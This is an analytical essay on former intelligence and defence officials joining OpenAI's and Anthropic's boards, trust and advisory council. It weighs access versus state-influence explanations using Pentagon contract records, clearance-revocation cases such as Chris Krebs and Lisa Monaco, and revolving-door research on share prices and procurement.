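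But by 2025 the labs hardly needed introductions to the Pentagon, because it was looking for them. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In its July statement, CDAO (2025) described a "commercial-first approach" and said it had used its own purchasing authority. The contracts were prototype "other transaction agreements", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible way to fund new technology without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts. Long experience with those regulations was therefore less useful here than it would be on a fighter jet contract.

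The contracts then gave the labs more access to the Pentagon. The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four labs could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and on the Pentagon's plans for AI. In return they would comment on its strategy for adopting frontier AI, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises with defence officials. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military, possibly in the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world.

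An engineer working inside a military command learns what its officers currently want, while a retired official can offer older knowledge and a wider range of contacts. Employees such as Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, handle the routine work of selling to government.

Introductions probably matter more before a lab has a contract, or with an agency that has never used its models. They might matter most when relations break down and the lab needs someone in government to return its calls. Such a breakdown tested Anthropic's ties in 2026.

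### Whom does the appointment reassure?

In June 2024 OpenAI needed to reassure people that it took safety seriously. Several leaders of one of its safety teams had quit, including Jan Leike, who accused the company of putting speed ahead of safety, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* described the new Safety and Security Committee, which Nakasone was joining, as an attempt to restore OpenAI's reputation with a wary public.

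The appointment impressed Warner, who called Nakasone a "huge get" and told Axios that nobody in the security community was more respected. Warner's opinion mattered because his committee oversaw the intelligence agencies. But his praise for the general does not show that he trusted the company any more than before.

To the agencies, a familiar name suggests that the lab takes secrecy seriously and that someone senior there will understand a complaint. Anthropic's council, which has former senators and congressional advisers from both parties, seems better designed for Congress, because legislators from either party could find someone on it they had worked with. Two of its members, Mike Kuiken and Josh Hodges, were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, when they joined.

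Customers may react differently to the same appointment. An American hospital might feel safer giving its records to a company with a former NSA director on the board. A German manufacturer might feel less safe, because part of the NSA's job is to collect intelligence on foreigners. Nakasone's appointment quickly drew both approval from Warner and alarm from Snowden.

Former security officials could reassure investors that a lab's weights were better protected and that it had a better chance of winning government business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as Anthropic's way of securing a place in a lucrative national security market. It is hard to tell whether many investors paid attention, because government contracts were small compared with the labs' other income.

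Leike complained that OpenAI was giving too little attention to the behaviour of its models. Appointing a general who knows how to stop Chinese hackers does not address that complaint. Giving computer scientists votes on the safety committee comes much closer, and OpenAI added Kolter later in 2024 and Christiano in 2026.

### Did the contracts follow the appointments?

If former officials bring in government work, contracts ought to come after they arrive. The record at the two labs is mixed.

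| Date | Appointments | Government work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By mid-2024 | Nakasone joins OpenAI's board in June | OpenAI is already working with the US military on cybersecurity; Anthropic has its first federal deployments |
| Late 2024 | None known | Anthropic reaches agencies through Palantir and Amazon; OpenAI forms a partnership with the defence company Anduril |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins Anthropic's trust | OpenAI wins a Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling |
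| July 2025 | None known | Anthropic, Google and xAI win contracts with the same ceiling |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces its council on the 27th | Anthropic offers Claude to all three branches of government for $1 on the 12th |
| February 2026 | Liddell, a borderline case, joins Anthropic's board | OpenAI expands its Pentagon contract, then agrees to work on classified networks |
| May 2026 | None known | The Pentagon announces classified-work agreements with OpenAI, Google and others, without Anthropic |
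| November 2026 | OpenAI hires Driscoll | No new Pentagon contract known |

The order of events at OpenAI seems to fit the access explanation. A year after Nakasone joined the board, OpenAI won a Defense Department contract, the first with the company that the department had listed on its website. Two months before the award, Sam Altman appeared with Nakasone at Vanderbilt University and said that OpenAI did "really want to engage in national security areas", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). Having a general on the stage and on the board may well have helped make that offer convincing.

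However, OpenAI was already doing cybersecurity work with the military when Nakasone joined its board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI appoints former NSA director to board of directors as cybersecurity expert*. Anthropic, Google and xAI also won Pentagon contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's, a month after OpenAI won its own. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to Google, the same amount that OpenAI and Anthropic received, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). Google had no national security advisory council, and if it or xAI had a director comparable to Nakasone, the tie was much less visible.

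Nakasone could have brought OpenAI's award forward by a few weeks at most, and even that is doubtful. The day after the award became public, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow "in the coming weeks" (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

Anthropic, by contrast, had government customers before it had a council. The council came six weeks after the Pentagon award and more than a year after the company's first federal deployments, which Anthropic mentioned when it announced the award. Just before that award, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research for the nuclear weapons programme, had agreed to make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff. Hruby and Gordon-Hagerty had both run the agency that oversees Livermore, but they joined the council only after the laboratory had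 become a customer. The simplest reading is that Anthropic won government business and then looked for people who understood the government as a customer.

The dates do not show whether the council helped Anthropic win the award. Recruiting eleven prominent people takes time, and some of them may have advised Anthropic informally before August. Fontaine joined the trust a month before the award, but a trustee's job is to choose directors, and there is no sign that he helped win it. Anthropic may also have wanted the council for the next contract, which would have covered classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign that agreement without limits on how the military could use its models.

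Driscoll, too, joined his lab after it had secured Pentagon work. OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to put its models on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). OpenAI hired Driscoll six months later. With so few labs, one or two coincidences could produce any of these patterns, so statistical studies of hundreds of connected firms are useful.

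### Ceilings and actual money

These contracts have so far been much smaller than the $200 million figure suggests. That figure is a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement. The labs still have to compete for individual task orders under it, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). An obligation is money that the government has legally committed but may not yet have paid.

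OpenAI's award now looks much like the big Pentagon technology contracts that promise a huge sum and guarantee only a fraction of it, although Breaking Defense initially contrasted it with them. HigherGov's database entry *HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026, still listed the Pentagon's total obligation to OpenAI as about $2 million, or one per cent of the ceiling. An amendment had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and raised the listed potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, listed a similar obligation of $1,999,998, but dates from August 2025 and may be out of date.

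These records may leave out classified orders, and they do not include whatever Anthropic earned through Palantir. Still, the known sums are small for companies of this size. Even the full $200 million would have been 2 per cent of the $10 billion in annual revenue OpenAI claimed in June 2025, and the $2 million was 0.02 per cent.

If the labs recruited former officials to win government revenue, they were expecting much larger contracts later. Anthropic has been willing to give up income in the meantime. Two weeks before Anthropic announced its advisory council, the government's central purchasing agency announced a $1 agreement covering Claude for all three branches of government (GSA, 2025).

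## How could the government's wishes reach a lab through these people?

There is no public evidence that a US agency has ever told a former official how to vote on a lab's board. The state-influence explanation does not depend on such orders, because former officials could also bring the government's wishes into a lab through how they think about threats, the people they still talk to, the secrets they know and the obligations they still have from their old jobs. At Anthropic, they could also do so by choosing like-minded directors.

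### A shared view of what is dangerous

Suppose a lab's directors are deciding whether to hold a model back for three more months of testing. A computer scientist on the board might ask what users could do with the model, while a former intelligence chief might ask what Chinese labs will release in the meantime. If the other directors accept the chief's question as the important one, delay starts to look riskier, and the board has moved towards the agencies' way of thinking before it votes. This can happen even if the former chief hasn't spoken to the government in years.

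The same outlook could also make a board more cautious. A former intelligence chief might ask whether a foreign service could steal the model, and oppose its release until the security team had a good answer.

Richard Fontaine's appointment to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is probably the best example at a frontier lab. In its announcement, Anthropic called support for democracy and global stability "a core pillar of its mission". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Fontaine would help the trust guide the company through decisions that would shape the global balance of power. People at security think tanks talk about technology in much the same way.

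However, Amodei also said he had "long believed" that democracies should lead in developing AI responsibly, so he did not learn this from Fontaine. When Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, he too said that its mission fitted his values and experience. Boards tend to recruit people who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom.

Jacob Davis made the fullest public argument about outlook, in a Jacobin article published the day Anthropic went public. He argues that Anthropic, the national security establishment and effective altruism are growing closer together. Effective altruism is a movement about how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Part of his evidence is Anthropic's choice of trustees, which he thinks shows how the company understands humanity's interests.

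Davis adds that Fontaine, besides running his think tank, is the North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private group of senior officials, business executives and academics from Europe, East Asia and North America. Its founders included David Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger, and the left has distrusted it since its 1975 report *The Crisis of Democracy*.

Davis's general point does not depend on a secret instruction, so the lack of evidence for one does not weaken it. The Trilateral Commission is weaker support. A report from half a century ago is very little evidence of how Fontaine would use his vote, and membership of an elite club is better evidence of whom he meets than of what he wants. Davis's essay is also awkward evidence for state influence, because if Anthropic already belonged to the security establishment, as Davis claims in his title, the government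 did not need Fontaine to win the company over.

### Old colleagues and Snowden's accusation

Informal contact could work faster. An NSA official worried about a model might call Nakasone, her old boss, instead of writing to OpenAI's lawyers. If he trusted her judgement, he might mention the problem to Sam Altman, who might take it seriously because it came from Nakasone. The agency would then have put a request to the chief executive without citing any legal authority, and the other directors might never find out.

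Such calls leave few traces, but outsiders have learned a little about other private meetings. The American Conservative describes a leaked booklet, uncovered in 2023, that lists Anthropic representatives at a closed workshop with senior CIA officials, including the agency's chief technology officer and its director of AI. Australian officials also took part in the workshop, which was part of an effort to explore how Western security services could use large language models.

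The booklet shows that the two sides met, but not that the CIA asked Anthropic for anything or that Anthropic agreed. It also suggests that a lab can meet senior intelligence officials without a council of their former colleagues, since Anthropic did not set up its council until 2025. Today the labs' Pentagon contracts also provide for regular briefings, so officials have other contacts at the labs to whom they can make requests.

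A retired official's contacts also lose their jobs. The Trump administration dismissed Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor as head of the NSA, and his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, in April 2025, according to two senior Democrats in Congress quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Haugh had served for just over a year. Nakasone surely still knows many people at the agency, but its two top leaders, whose calls would have mattered most, were gone ten months after he joined OpenAI's board.

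Edward Snowden called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). He said there was "one reason" for it but did not spell it out. Since Snowden exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, he probably meant that the agency would gain access to what people tell ChatGPT.

Nakasone would be a poor means of getting customers' data to the NSA. A director does not handle that data, so he would have to persuade engineers to copy it in secret and rely on all of them to keep quiet. When he joined the board, the NSA had a much easier method that did not require a former NSA director on a company's board. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Snowden's documents showed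 the agency collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook in this way.

A day later Snowden raised a different worry, which is harder to dismiss. According to The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*, he said that AI, combined with two decades of surveillance data, would "put truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few". The agency could buy a model and run it on the data it already has, without OpenAI betraying a single customer. Nakasone's role would then be to help with the sale or to reassure uneasy directors. This is close to what the access explanation describes, and it shows that access can have serious consequences for the public even if the government never influences the lab.

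### Warnings that nobody else can check

A former intelligence chief can tell a board that a threat is grave but that he can't explain how he knows. He would break the law by sharing the evidence, so his colleagues have to decide how far to trust him without seeing it. They may assume he knows more than he can say, even if he has seen nothing secret since he retired.

Advice like this is hard for a company to judge. In the 1970s, for example, IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, and consulted the NSA about it. IBM kept the reasons for part of the design secret, and many outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness there. Around 1990, two academic researchers published a new way of attacking ciphers and found that this part of the design resisted it unusually well. IBM had already known about the attack but had stayed silent after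 talking to the NSA. However, the agency had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that could find the key in a few days by trying one possibility after another.

Three decades after IBM's work, RSA Security made a random number generator backed by the NSA the default in one of its products. Documents leaked by Snowden suggested that the generator had a back door. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making the generator the default, and RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. The NSA gave IBM some good advice and some bad, and it gave RSA terrible advice, but neither company's customers could tell at the time whether the advice was good. The agency dealt with both companies directly. A former official on a lab's board could make similar advice more persuasive, because the other directors know him and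 he owes them loyalty.

Boards can check what they are told by hiring independent experts, asking for whatever evidence is public, or sending an executive with a clearance to hear the classified version from the government. A lab also sees many of the attacks on its own network, so a warning about hackers is relatively easy to test. If the directors wrongly believe such a warning, they will usually spend too much on security, which few of the labs' critics would object to.

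A claim about a rival country's progress could do more harm. If a former official told his colleagues that a Chinese lab was about to overtake them, they might cut their own testing short to stay ahead. They could check the claim against models Chinese companies have released, but not against anything the companies have kept private.

### Obligations that outlast the job

People who receive a clearance sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and the government enforces it strictly. In 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. A director would normally tell the rest of the board anything he knew that mattered to a decision, but a former head of the NSA may have to keep some of it to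 himself.

Retired regular officers who draw military pay, as career generals usually do, also remain subject to military law, and the government can recall them to active duty. In November 2025 the Pentagon said it might recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, to face a court-martial after he appeared in a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders.

None of these obligations lets an agency tell a director how to vote. Secrecy agreements only restrict the disclosure of secrets, and nobody has suggested that a retired general could be court-martialed over a decision to approve an AI model. Still, the Kelly case shows that the Pentagon will at least threaten to use its power over retired officers to punish them for what they say in civilian life.

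Security clearances are easier to use as pressure, because the government can quickly revoke a former official's clearance and can also suspend those of the official's colleagues, as it did with Chris Krebs.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

In 2018 Trump made Krebs the first director of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks and election systems from hackers. Trump fired him in 2020, after CISA called that year's presidential election the most secure in American history. By April 2025 Krebs was the chief intelligence and public policy officer of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025) describes him as a lifelong Republican.

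On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance that Krebs still held. The White House order, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, also told them to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs", including SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances were "consistent with the national interest". Trump also told the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to examine Krebs's conduct in office and six years of CISA's work.

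The government could put such pressure on a lab by revoking other employees' security clearances over the lab's association with one person. A company without cleared staff cannot bid for certain contracts, as Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025) pointed out, so its managers would have a reason to part with that person or to placate the White House.

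SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. It still promised to cooperate with the review and called the White House "a crucial collaborator". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Former cyber official Chris Krebs to leave SentinelOne* (2025), several cybersecurity professionals condemned the order privately to reporters, but many firms in the industry said nothing in public.

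Krebs resigned a week after the order to fight the investigation. "This is my decision, and mine alone," he told his colleagues in an email quoted by SecurityWeek's *Krebs Exits SentinelOne After Security Clearance Pulled*, and the chief executive wrote to staff that Krebs left with the company's full respect. Outsiders cannot know whether SentinelOne would have kept him for long. A lab that runs its models on classified networks would probably have more cleared engineers than SentinelOne did, so a similar order could do it more harm.

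But Trump was punishing Krebs for something Krebs had done in government, and did not ask SentinelOne to change a product or share any data. The order led to Krebs leaving the company, whereas under the state-influence explanation the government would have worked through him. The order fits that explanation only indirectly, because other former officials might become more careful about crossing the president, and other companies might prefer to hire people he likes.

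### The demand that Microsoft dismiss Lisa Monaco

Five months later Trump put pressure on Microsoft, a much larger company. In July 2025 Microsoft had hired Lisa Monaco as president of global affairs, in charge of its dealings with foreign governments. She had been Barack Obama's homeland security and counterterrorism adviser and then Joe Biden's deputy attorney general, and had also run the Justice Department's national security division. John Carlin, whom OpenAI's safety committee retained as an adviser, later ran the same division.

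On 26 September Trump wrote that Microsoft should fire Lisa Monaco immediately. He called her a "menace" to national security and pointed to Microsoft's large government contracts (The Washington Times, 2025). He also argued that she had lost her security clearances, which he had revoked himself in March (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco*, 2025). A president can revoke a former official's clearance and then use its absence as a reason for her employer to fire her.

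Microsoft declined to comment, according to *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired* (Smith, 2025). It also seems to have ignored Trump's demand to fire Monaco, because seven months later the invitation to *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (Microsoft, 2026), an event in Berlin, still gave her the same title. Microsoft may have been safer because the government depends so heavily on its software. Trump also gave no formal order in Monaco's case, though he had given one against SentinelOne.

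Krebs and Monaco held senior security posts, and the president treated both as enemies. A lab that hires such a person may gain contacts in the agencies but lose favor with the White House. At least two members of Anthropic's advisory council, David Cohen and Christopher Fonzone, served the same two presidents as Monaco, and no one has reported that Anthropic dropped them.

Many other former officials have lost their clearances. Axios reported that Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former intelligence officials on his first day back in office. PBS News reported that in August 2025 his administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials.

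Judges have set some limits on the government's power to revoke clearances. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the government from summarily revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers. Judges of the same court had already issued four similar rulings in favour of law firms. All five cases involved lawyers whom the government had punished for representing its opponents, so a company director would have to persuade a court to extend the same protection to him. But according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the administration's lawyer told an appeals court in May 2026 that judges may not review a president's reasons for revoking a clearance, even if the reason was the holder's race or refusal to pay a bribe.

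The government can also pressure a lab directly, without going through its advisers or directors. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Trump barred the company from federal work (Ma, 2026).

### Has Anthropic's trust moved from safety to security?

Trustees could influence Anthropic for longer than any single piece of advice. A trustee with a security background could help elect a director who shares their views, and that director would then vote on contracts and releases for years. Trustees also help choose the next trustees, so a few appointments can change the outlook of the whole group.

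If Anthropic and the security establishment are growing closer, the trust's membership should show it. Anthropic named the five founding trustees in 2023 after a year-long search by its board, and four of them have since left.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The board picks the founding trustees | Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah |
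| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Christiano, Robinson, Bahl, Shah |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Robinson, Bahl, Shah |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | Robinson, Bahl, Shah, Fontaine |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Robinson and Bahl leave | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
| Between January and August 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke |
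| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs |

The trust has lost its AI safety specialists. Christiano was the only founding trustee who did technical research on making AI safe, and nobody with a similar career has replaced him in more than two years. Robinson, who ran an effective altruist organisation in 2023 and now leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has also left, as has Matheny, who had written about the risk of human extinction before he went into government. On a broad definition, three of the five founding trustees were AI safety figures, and none of the current four is. These departures also weaken Davis's claim about effective altruism, because the trustee with the closest ties to the movement left ten months before his essay appeared.

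The evidence for a move towards security is weaker. The trust began with one former security official, Matheny, and then had none for eighteen months. Since then it has had one, Fontaine, or two if Stubbs's role in the JASON advisory group counts. Matheny had been closer to the intelligence services' work than Fontaine, because he had run a research agency for them. In 2023 Anthropic already listed national security among the backgrounds it wanted in trustees, in nearly the same words as the 2026 prospectus.

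The number of prominent figures from public life, such as Bernanke and Cuéllar, has grown. When Cuéllar joined the trust, he was leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He also knew a good deal about AI, having helped to lead California's working group on frontier models.

Anthropic's stated reasons for these appointments have been partly geopolitical. When Cuéllar joined, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said it needed people who understood how AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition", according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic gave a different reason for Bernanke's appointment, saying he would help it understand AI's effects on jobs and the economy and contribute to its economic research.

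Some of the departures have innocent explanations. Christiano left to work on AI safety for the government, and Robinson and Bahl had served for more than two years in posts with one-year terms. A trust that oversees a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may also want members who can stand up to heads of state and large investors. But none of this explains why the trust has not found another AI safety researcher. It could still appoint one to its empty fifth seat.

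The trust's choice of directors is a better test of whether Fontaine has made a difference. Before he joined, it had chosen two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Since then it has added Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance chief, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of a drug company. Fontaine may well have helped to choose Liddell, since he had one of the trust's three votes at the end of January 2026, two weeks before Liddell joined the board. But none of the four directors came from defence or intelligence, so if Fontaine wanted to fill the board with security officials, he has not succeeded.

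Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect trustees to interfere in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their job was to consider extreme events, for instance by giving the company's leaders a reason to protect its models against attacks by foreign states. Fontaine is clearly suited to that job, whatever his views on the Pentagon. But trustees also advise the board and the executives, and no announcement specifies which subjects he raises with them.

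### When a government has its own seat

Some governments do not rely on former officials' outlook or friendships. They choose directors themselves, or hold shares with special rights.

The United States requires government-approved directors at some defence contractors that foreigners own. If a foreign company buys an American firm that does classified work, the government may insist on a special security agreement. The owner can keep some representatives on the American firm's board, but independent directors must outnumber them. These outside directors must be US citizens with clearances, and the Pentagon must approve them. For more sensitive secrets, it may demand a proxy agreement, under which the foreign owner gives almost all of its voting rights to approved Americans.

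BAE Systems, a British arms company, runs its American subsidiary under a special security agreement. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, became chairman of the subsidiary's board in 2012. His career resembles those of the people on Anthropic's council, but the government had to approve him, and directors like him must see that the company follows the agreement and report any breach. Nakasone needed no such approval to join OpenAI's board, and he has no comparable duty to report to the Pentagon. But an approved director's job is to keep American secrets away from foreign owners, and it doesn't extend to telling the company what to make.

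The US government has broader rights at US Steel. Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025 after agreeing to give the government a "golden share", which carries special powers without a normal investor's stake. The president can use it to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production or jobs abroad, or closing certain plants early. He can also appoint a director. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its Granite City works in Illinois. It dropped the plan after the commerce secretary reportedly warned its chief executive that Trump would use the share to block it.

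A former general on an AI lab's board who wanted a similar result would need most of his fellow directors to agree with him, whereas no one had to persuade US Steel's directors that Granite City was good for the company.

The Chinese state has similar powers inside some technology companies. In April 2021 a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, bought one per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese sister app, Douyin, and trains large AI models. The stake gave the firm the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it appointed Wu Shugang, a government official.

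The Communist Party also has committees inside many Chinese companies. Its rules call for a party organisation wherever three or more members work together, and Chinese law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Committees in private companies have a vaguer role, and their influence varies widely.

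A government that appoints a director can usually replace him if he stops serving its interests, but neither the Pentagon nor the NSA can remove Nakasone from OpenAI's board or Fontaine from Anthropic's trust. Either man can openly disagree with the administration and keep his seat. However, informal pressure on them would be harder to see than the president's veto at US Steel. Shareholders there knew the veto existed and roughly what it covered, while the public would have no way of knowing that a former colleague had asked Nakasone for a favour.

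## What does research on politically connected companies show?

Private favours leave no public record, but their combined effects may show up in statistics. Economists have compared the contracts, share prices and hiring of politically connected companies with those of other companies. If connections help companies, the connected ones should win more business. They should also sometimes do things that help politicians but cost shareholders money, if the connections give politicians influence over them.

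Most American studies examine only whether companies benefit. The best evidence that politicians benefit comes from France. In 2013, a Chinese rule forced officials off company boards, which gave researchers an unusual chance to see what happens when connections suddenly end.

### How many officials move to defence companies?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 52 defence contractors in 2006 employed 2,435 former Defense Department officials whose new jobs were subject to legal restrictions. At least 422 could have worked on contracts connected with their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO did not conclude that any of them had broken the rules.

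In 2021 GAO published a new count, covering 14 large contractors. In 2019 these companies employed 1,718 people who had left the Defense Department since 2014 after serving as senior officials or as acquisition officials, who manage its purchases. That was 1.7 per cent of the about 100,000 such officials who had left in those years, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone else who had left. These contractors hire former soldiers and civil servants of every rank, and people with influence over contracts were, if anything, slightly less likely to work there.

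*1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021) gives the figures for four of the companies.

| Company | Former senior or acquisition officials in 2019 | Pentagon contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raytheon | 315 | $7.5 billion |
| Northrop Grumman | 289 | $4.8 billion |
| General Dynamics | 287 | $4.4 billion |
| Lockheed Martin | 253 | $13.4 billion |

Lockheed Martin had the fewest former officials of the four companies and by far the most business. The number of former officials at a company is therefore a poor guide to its contracts, but the comparison doesn't prove that the officials were useless, because the companies sell different things.

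Of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, 26 went to work for companies with significant defence business as executives, advisers, directors or lobbyists (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The count came from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Hartung (2023), writing for the institute, found that 15 of these officers had gone to small and mid-sized contractors and only five to the ten largest. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had earlier identified 380 high-ranking officials who moved to contractors between 2008 and 2018.

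Many of the smaller companies make new technology. Responsible Statecraft reported that General Mike Murray, who had run the Army's modernisation command, joined the boards of three young defence technology firms, and that General Stephen Townsend, the former head of Africa Command, went to a counter-drone company. Some former officials now run such companies. Bloomberg Government's *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom* (2026) profiled Brian Carbaugh, a former CIA officer who co-founded the data analytics company Andesite and became its chief executive.

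Britain has similar cases. A special adviser left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023 and joined Helsing, a German military AI company, that November. By February the adviser had returned to the ministry for a meeting alongside Helsing. Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had broken a rule.

When Nakasone joined a technology company's board a few months after retiring, he did what most recent four-star officers had done. Such moves may benefit the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, argues that former officials help industry understand what the military needs and help the military understand what industry can offer. The number of officials who make these moves doesn't show whether companies pay them for that understanding or for something less legitimate.

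### What a hire does to the share price

*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) uses investors' estimates to measure what a former official is worth to a company. Investors have a reason to estimate this correctly, because they lose money if they are wrong.

The researchers identified the 383 people who held Defense Department posts requiring Senate approval under the four presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. They used more than 7,000 news reports and other documents to trace where each person worked in the two years before and after holding the post, and when each new job became public. They found 109 announcements that a listed company had hired someone who had left one of these posts.

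A share price can rise on the day of an announcement simply because the whole market rose. So for each company Luechinger and Moser looked at an earlier period and estimated how its shares usually moved with the market. They then calculated the part of the movement on the announcement day that the market did not explain, which economists call the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

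Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day the company hires a former Pentagon official, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If the share rises by 2 per cent instead, the abnormal return is 0.8 per cent.

That 0.8 per cent could reflect other news. Companies often name new directors at their annual meetings, when they also announce profits and dividends. Luechinger and Moser therefore excluded hires that coincided with other important news on the same day. They also excluded companies whose shares were rarely traded. This left 85 hires of 59 people by 75 firms. They then repeated the calculation using false dates, between 30 and 150 trading days before the real ones, and found no effect. That makes it less likely that these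 companies' shares were rising anyway.

Across the 85 hires, the average abnormal return was 0.79 per cent on the day and 1.05 per cent over two days. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.79 per cent is $79 million, far more than a director's pay. But the result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that if hires had no effect, chance would produce a result this large up to one time in ten. The result also depends partly on a few extreme cases. When the two economists removed the highest and lowest 5 per cent of returns, the effect was no longer significant under one of their two methods of calculating the margin of error.

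The results were firmer when people moved from companies into government. When the Pentagon appointed someone from a company, the company's shares rose by an average of 0.82 per cent that day, and by 1.20 per cent if the appointment was largely a surprise. Investors seem to have been more confident about the value of a connection to a serving official than to one who had just left office.

Luechinger and Moser overstate their case on hires when they write that it was hard to think of explanations other than conflicts of interest. They note themselves that former officials can teach a company how the Pentagon works, which is useful even if nobody does the company a favour. Investors may also take a hire as a sign that a company is about to pursue military work. OpenAI's appointment of Nakasone would have given them that information even if he had never contacted former colleagues on its behalf.

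Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, collected the careers of board members at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index and looked at what happened to share prices when a company nominated someone with a political past. Shares rose by an average of 0.69 per cent over two days. Luechinger and Moser found a larger gain for board seats, 1.29 per cent. They also note that Goldman and colleagues found no gain when the same companies nominated directors without political connections, so investors were not just reacting to the appointment of a new director.

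Luechinger and Moser (2020) studied 29 years of companies hiring former members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and found that the companies' share prices also rose. Commissioners do not buy weapons, so the gain cannot come only from defence contracts.

Studies of companies connected to a single politician have produced mixed results. Luechinger and Moser describe one that found that shares of companies connected to Dick Cheney, then vice-president, did not react to important news about him or his health. Another found that companies close to Timothy Geithner gained when Obama chose him as Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. A connection to one official may be worth much more in a crisis than in an ordinary year.

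### When the friend in office leaves

Researchers cannot tell from share prices whether companies gain from an official's knowledge or from his contacts. To separate the two, they need a case where his contacts lose power but his knowledge stays the same.

When Republicans won control of both the House and the Senate in 1994, directors with Republican ties gained more powerful friends but no new knowledge of procurement. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, found that companies whose boards had ties to the winning party then received significantly more government contracts, while those with ties to the losing party received fewer. The difference remained after they accounted for industry and several other company characteristics.
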